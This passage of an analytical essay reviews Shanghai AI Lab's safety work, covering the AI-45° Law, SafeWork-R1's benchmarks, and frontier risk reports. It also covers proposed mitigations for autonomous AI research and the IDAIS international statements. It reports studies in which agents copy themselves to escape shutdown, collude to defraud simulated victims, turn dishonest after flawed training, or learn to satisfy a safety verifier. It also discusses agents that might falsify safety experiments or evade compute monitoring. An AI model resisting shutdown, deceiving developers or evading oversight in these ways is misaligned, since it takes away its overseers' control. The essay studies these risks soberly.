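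A deeper problem with the comparison to Pearl, which the essay does not discuss, is that his rungs classify questions about the world, while the paper's layers classify ways of training and inspecting models, so the layers don't correspond to the rungs. Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it intervenes on the model just as much as learning from feedback does. The paper puts world models in the top layer, but a world model that predicts what will happen if a robot opens a valve answers an intervention question, which belongs on Pearl's middle rung. A counterfactual question would be whether a tank that burst while the valve was shut would have survived if the robot had opened the valve.

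Pearl's ladder also has an order that the safety ladder lacks. Each of Pearl's rungs needs something that the rung below cannot supply, as in the kidney-stone example. Nobody has shown that first-layer methods cannot teach reflection, and the laboratory has used one of them, supervised fine-tuning, to start teaching a model to reflect.

A model that reflects well may still be unsafe. Predicting the consequences of its own behaviour would help a model avoid harm, but it would also help a model with bad goals work out which behaviour gets past its testers. World models and reasoning therefore belong on both axes of the 45° graph, and progress on them does not show whether the balance has shifted towards safety or capability.

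### SafeWork-R1

The main attempt to put the law into practice is SafeWork-R1, a model that works with text and images. *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the laboratory's technical report, lists more than a hundred contributors, with Zhou as scientific director and Lu as overall technical lead. The team started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further in four stages:

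1. Supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions taught the model to reason step by step and to check itself.
2. Reinforcement learning first improved its general ability, then trained ability, safety and values together. The team chose this order because models tend to forget safety training when harder training follows it.
3. Another round favoured shorter reasoning, because long reasoning often contained harmful material even when the final answer was safe.
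4. The last stage taught the model to search for information and to judge how confident it should be in its answer.

Much of the reward comes from three verifiers, which are models that grade answers. The safety verifier checks for harmful content and needless refusals. The value verifier judges answers to moral conflicts in fields such as healthcare and journalism. The team trained the knowledge verifier to mark down correct answers that look like lucky guesses, which a reward based only on the final answer would miss.

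The team reports average gains over the base model of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45% on seven general benchmarks. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50 to 60 would count as 20%. The scores themselves give a clearer picture:

| Score (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, average of four tests | 63.4 | 89.2 |
| – SIUO, one of the four | 38.2 | 90.5 |
| Values, average of two tests | 49.9 | 64.9 |
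| General ability, average of five tests | 61.2 | 68.9 |
| – Olympiad problems, one of the five | 40.4 | 59.9 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Confident but wrong answers when searching | 43 | 8 |

In each of the two main averages, a single test accounts for half the gain. For safety, that test is SIUO, which uses harmless-looking text and images that can lead a model to a dangerous answer. Confident errors on the search tasks fell substantially, and accuracy on those tasks rose from 26% to 43%. But the model became 11 points worse at following instructions. The team describes this as "no significant drop", although it is larger than the average gain in general ability, which was less than 8 points.

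These averages also allow a literal test of the law. The base model starts at 61 for capability and 63 for safety, almost on the diagonal. SafeWork-R1 ends at 69 and 89, so the path between them rises at about 73° and ends 20 points above the diagonal, where a model is not supposed to stay for long. The team nevertheless presents the result as achieving the AI-45° Law. Other benchmarks would put both models elsewhere on the graph, so the mismatch is little evidence against SafeWork-R1, but it does show that the team is not using "45°" as a measurable guide.

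The results show that safety training need not make a model less capable overall, at least on these tests and from this starting point. The team also applied the method to three other models. But the base model had none of the extra reasoning training, so the safety training may still have limited the gain in general ability. A fairer comparison would use a copy of the base model with the same reasoning training and no safety training, which might have scored higher still on general ability.

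The team's safety tests may also have favored the model. They chose the risk categories in the safety verifier's training data to be consistent with the evaluation benchmarks, which makes it easier to score well on them. In a separate test, they tried to talk the model into harmful answers over several turns of conversation. SafeWork-R1 stayed harmless 90% of the time, against 61% for the base model and 81% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the safety verifier scored the answers, and it had also supplied rewards in training, so the model may partly have learned to give answers that the verifier scores as safe. Team members who read some of the conversations found harmful content that the verifier had not scored as very harmful, which they acknowledge as a limitation of the method.

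The benchmarks mostly test whether a model avoids harmful content, gives warnings and makes sound moral judgements. They do not measure whether it would copy itself, seek power or deceive its developers, which are the dangers the red lines address. The team claims that SafeWork-R1, unlike its rivals, "never employs deceptive strategies", but the evidence is an analysis of the language in its conversations with study participants, which can detect a manipulative tone but not a calm, well-worded lie.

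The essay raises a different objection, that SafeWork-R1's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do not obviously differ from the standard training of leading models, whereas work on AI that is safe by design usually looks for new architectures or mathematical guarantees. That seems right about the overall training method, though the knowledge verifier and the training on confidence are more specific contributions.

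### Safety as continuing adaptation

In the ICML paper, Sun and colleagues revise the programme. They argue that safeguards added after training are brittle, and that even built-in safety cannot be a one-time guarantee, because attackers and circumstances change. They propose "safe-by-coevolution", in which safety works more like an immune system. They say a system needs to withstand known threats (resistance) and to recover and learn from unforeseen ones (resilience).

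Their proposed design has four parts. A fast model screens each request and passes it to a slow model, which reasons about it and drafts an answer. The fast model then checks the answer before release. In a "safety wind tunnel", an attacker model invents new attacks and a verifier decides which ones succeeded, and the fast and slow models then train on the failures. The fourth part is the outside world, where real users and attackers reveal problems that nobody simulated. In the preprint, they describe this design but do not build or test it.

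Five new levels extend the Causal Ladder. The first two, alignment and intervention, correspond to its lower layers. The other three divide the reflectable layer:

- In mimetic reflection, a system learns to anticipate risks by imitating behaviour that has proved safe.
- In evolutionary reflection, its safety mechanisms keep adapting as its abilities and surroundings change.
- In verifiable reflection, it can prove mathematically that its safety guarantees hold.

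This is clearer than the original top layer because the last level sets a definite standard. The preprint does not explain how a learning system could meet that standard in an open-ended environment.

Sun and colleagues also argue formally that safety can last. They assume that some first system meets their conditions for safety, and that any system that meets them can be upgraded in a way that ensures it still does. By induction, every later system upgraded this way also meets the conditions.

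The proof is valid, but nearly all of the difficulty lies in satisfying the second assumption. An upgrade method that worked 99% of the time would have only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 independent upgrades without a failure. The authors also expect dangers to push systems outside M, which contradicts the assumption. Their remedy, "reset-and-recover", is to stop the system, go back to trusted earlier versions, redefine the safety conditions and start again. That could work for failures that people notice in time and can undo. But the red lines mark harms that the authors call irreversible, and one of the five is deception about the other four.

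The preprint also takes a position on goals, which the causal research left open. Some researchers want to keep advanced AI as a tool with no goals of its own. Sun and colleagues prefer to let systems form their own goals under continual supervision, because they think stable, safe goals would keep behaviour consistent in new situations. They accept that such goals could drift, and propose to control this with red-teaming and causal reasoning. But causal reasoning cannot show whether a goal is good, as the example of the hospital that rewards early discharge illustrates. Letting systems form their own goals also removes a protection that the tool approach would keep, since the preprint itself cites the hypothesis that AI is most dangerous when it combines intelligence, the power to act and goals of its own.

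## What has Lu supported on dangerous AI capabilities and international cooperation?

The red and yellow lines in the AI-45° paper are useful only if someone tests models against them. Shanghai AI Laboratory published its first attempt at such testing in July 2025. Lu has also signed or co-written several international proposals about the same dangers. All these documents are joint work, and Lu's role ranges from directing the technical work to adding a signature.

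### The laboratory's risk reports

Lu and Jing Shao were the overall technical leads of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), so Lu had more influence on it than most of its three dozen authors. The team tested 18 language models from seven developers.

Their method comes from a framework that the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. It breaks each danger into three parts. The deployment environment is where the model runs and what it can reach. The threat source is whoever or whatever would cause the harm, such as a criminal user, the model itself or many systems acting together. The enabling capability is the ability the model would need. For instance, a model that writes persuasive messages can't defraud anyone until it has a way to send them and someone with a motive directs it to.

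The red and yellow lines sort models into three zones. Models in the green zone are fit for routine use with monitoring. Those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and restricted use, and those in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further until their makers have reduced the risk. No model reached the red zone in July 2025. The table also includes additions from a February 2026 update.

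| Risk area | Result, July 2025 | Added in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green | Limited success on harder attack scenarios |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Newer reasoning models are more persuasive |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A little bad training data can spread dishonesty |
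| Uncontrolled AI research | All green | Agents can pick up unsafe habits as they gain memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Some models copy themselves to escape a shutdown |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given | No update |

The green result for AI research is based only on a test for models that pretend to share their developers' goals. The paper lists systems that could automate AI research among the things it did not assess.

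The collusion test shows why the scores are hard to interpret. The experimenters built a simulated social network with public posts, private messages and payments, and told ten agents to defraud the other hundred. They tried different models as the fraudsters but used the same Qwen model for every victim. When DeepSeek-R1 played the fraudsters, 41 of the 100 victims lost money, compared with 17 when the fraudsters could not coordinate. The Llama models never defrauded more than four victims.

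A model's safety score in this test is the share of victims who kept their money. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.59 and the smallest Llama 0.98, but the researchers think the weaker models mostly lacked the skill to talk victims into paying. A score like this falls when a model becomes more competent, even if it is no more likely to attempt fraud. Shanghai AI Lab warns that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion are gradually falling in newer models, and suggests that capability may be outpacing safety. At least for collusion, some of that fall could come from capability alone. The harm to victims is the same either way, but the distinction matters for the 45° graph, where safety and capability are supposed to be separate axes.

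### The 2026 update

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) revised five of the seven areas and added 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Lu is the eighteenth of 21 authors and is not one of the three co-leads.

Some of the new findings concern how a model's behavior can change after development. Further training in which only 1–5% of the data was flawed could make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects. Agents that stored memories and built their own tools sometimes learned unsafe shortcuts and reused them in later tasks. Explicit safety reminders helped in some cases but left substantial risk.

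Contrary to expectations, the researchers found that attacks on agents succeeded less often after the agents read Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrote their own instructions. They attribute this to the forum's content, since 38% of its top posts were about safety or attacks. A forum focused on other topics might have had a different effect, and the researchers tested only a few open models.

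The update also tests defences. Training two older Qwen models to resist persuasion reduced their opinion shifts by 62% and 49%. In cybersecurity, setting attacking models against defending ones raised the success rate of repairs by more than 30%.

The new self-replication test used the older models from 2025. Each agent ran as an online service on a cluster of computers and was told to keep the service available while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. The agent could succeed only by starting a separate copy that the process would not shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%, while 14 of the 21 model variants never did. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 20% of runs but made too many copies in 80%.

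Liu and colleagues conclude that "survival threats fundamentally alter model behavior". The test doesn't establish a survival drive, though, because they told each agent that it "must take appropriate measures" to keep the service running, and an agent that copied itself may have been following that instruction. The result is still worrying, because an operator could give a similar instruction without expecting the agent to copy itself.

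The laboratory has a conflict of interest because it both builds and grades AI models. In its defence, every model on the two lists came from another developer, the laboratory published its methods, and Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests. But Concordia AI also co-wrote the framework, and the laboratory left out its own models, even though SafeWork-R1, released in 2025, would have been an obvious candidate for the update.

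The zones also depend on thresholds that the laboratory calls preliminary, and it concedes that a determined attacker might get more out of the models than its testers did. A green rating therefore means only that these tests found no serious warning sign, not that the model is safe. The summary table doesn't assign zones, and the update's conclusion calls current risks "manageable".

### When AI does AI research

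One of the red lines from the 2024 Beijing meeting is that no AI system should improve itself without human approval and help. But a manager can approve a change without understanding it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) proposes what developers need to have in place before such approval is meaningful. Lu is one of the paper's 13 authors, who come from Chinese and Western institutions. Joshua Clymer and Isabella Duan were the core contributors. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, organised by the Safe AI Forum, which also runs the IDAIS meetings.

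They set two thresholds. The first is the point at which AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering. A company has reached it if giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The second is the point at which agents can produce catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. "Catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The definition also requires "little compute", but it counts up to 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training as little.

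Two safeguards should be in place before the first threshold, and two more before the second:

1. Developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and judged safe. Otherwise an agent with bad goals could corrupt training data, falsify a safety experiment or fail to report another model's misbehaviour.
2. They should be able to detect serious misuse of computing power by their own agents, which might run unauthorized research on the company's servers. The detection tools must work even against an agent that tries to evade them, and the company needs a plan for restricting or shutting down suspicious agents.
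3. They should quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used only inside the company. Government testers in Britain and the United States assessed models only before outside release, so they could miss these.
4. They should secure their critical software against well-funded hackers, insiders and AI systems that try to copy themselves out. A stolen model might keep improving after the theft.

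The first safeguard is the hardest to maintain, because staff will understand less of the work as agents do more of it. Other AI systems could help check the work, but Clymer and colleagues say developers shouldn't rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. Lu's laboratory would have trouble meeting that standard, since it relied on SafeWork-R1's safety verifier to score the conversation test.

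The authors acknowledge how speculative the second threshold is and that AI progress may never reach it. They also note that the spread of powerful AI could have benefits, such as stronger defences and less concentrated power. Their thresholds are meant to help people communicate and do not bind any company.

Clymer and colleagues projected that by early 2027 agents might complete software tasks that take an expert a full working week. In April 2026, scientists at an IDAIS meeting in London stated that leading systems were already doing coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks. Clymer and colleagues also estimated that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a company that began when their paper appeared would still not be ready.

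The third safeguard also has a gap. American and Chinese companies would each inform their own government, but neither government would have to tell the other.

### The Venice and Shanghai statements

IDAIS lists Lu as a signatory of its statements from Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, which address international cooperation. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), started the IDAIS meetings in 2023 with Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin.

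The Venice text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), argues that loss of control or misuse of advanced AI could harm everyone, so countries should cooperate on safety even while competing on capability. It makes three main proposals.

The first is for emergency preparedness. Each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on model registration, incident reporting and contingency plans. Countries could enforce the rules by requiring compliance for access to their markets.

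Under the second, a developer would have to present a "safety case" before deploying a model above a set level of capability. A safety case is a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. Independent auditors would check it, and monitoring would continue after release. The signatories think testing can reveal dangers but cannot guarantee safety on its own.

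The third is for research on how governments can verify what developers, and eventually other governments, say about their AI. Possible methods include outside audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories want funding for independent safety and verification research to grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development.

The Venice statement calls for "early-warning thresholds" that work in the same way as the yellow line in the AI-45° paper, which appeared three months later. Yang Chao, the paper's first author, signed the statement in Venice too. The discussions there probably influenced the yellow line, though either Lu or Yang could have brought the idea to Venice.

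The Shanghai meeting was about deception. Its signatories say that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at control. According to the organisers' summary on the IDAIS page, they make three requests. Developers should have to provide safety assurance through evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring before and after release. Countries should agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design.

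Lu's laboratory published its first risk report in the same month and put most models in the green zone for deception. This rating is consistent with a statement about "some" systems, but someone who read only the report would be less worried.

Making a red line verifiable is harder than agreeing to it. In the laboratory's self-replication test, an agent that copies itself is following an instruction to keep a service running. One red line forbids AI from copying itself without human approval, so an inspector would need a rule for whether such an instruction counts as approval.

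A signature shows that Lu agreed with a statement, but it doesn't show who wrote it or which parts Lu thought most important. The Shanghai statement is also not an outside endorsement of the laboratory's programme, because the laboratory co-hosted the meeting, Zhou attended, and the request for safe-by-design research matches work that the laboratory was already doing. However, signatories such as Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell were interested in AI safety independently of the laboratory.

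### Singapore, London and what governments have done

Lu spoke about the AI-45° Law at the Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025. The conference led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which aims to identify technical research that people with different views on AI can agree is valuable. Euronews (2025) reported that the priorities include thresholds for deciding when to intervene, more accurate evaluations, and tests for dangerous behaviour such as AI operating outside human control. Such a list is easier to agree on than the Venice proposals because it doesn't require a government to let inspectors in or a company to delay a product.

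The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) continues this work with principles for deploying and running AI systems, including that people should be able to interrupt them and that groups of AI agents should remain stable.

IDAIS met again in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints the resulting statement. The text does not mention Lu, so it is not evidence of Lu's views. The London signatories expected people with very limited resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and thought some damage was already likely. Two months earlier, Liu and colleagues had rated the threat from high-level autonomous attacks as low. The contrast shows how quickly a reassuring test result can go out of date, although the two judgements concern different things, since a person using AI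 can do more than an AI acting alone.

The London proposals are more specific than those from Venice. The signatories want developers and governments to agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release. They want the agreement to be a legal compact because they consider voluntary promises insufficient. Delay matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall them after release. To limit biological misuse, the signatories want mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, and access to the most dangerous capabilities restricted to vetted users. They say the United States and China have a particular responsibility for coordination.

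Governments have moved in the same general direction but have taken on few firm obligations. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi supporting secure and trustworthy AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. In July, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency-response systems, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

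That sounds close to the Venice statement, and the IDAIS scientists presented their Shanghai statement to senior Chinese officials. But many other people were making similar requests, so it's hard to know how much influence the statements had. The same month, China's World AI Conference backed an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). An intergovernmental body like this could one day do the checking that the Venice and Shanghai statements call for, if its members gave it the power to inspect.
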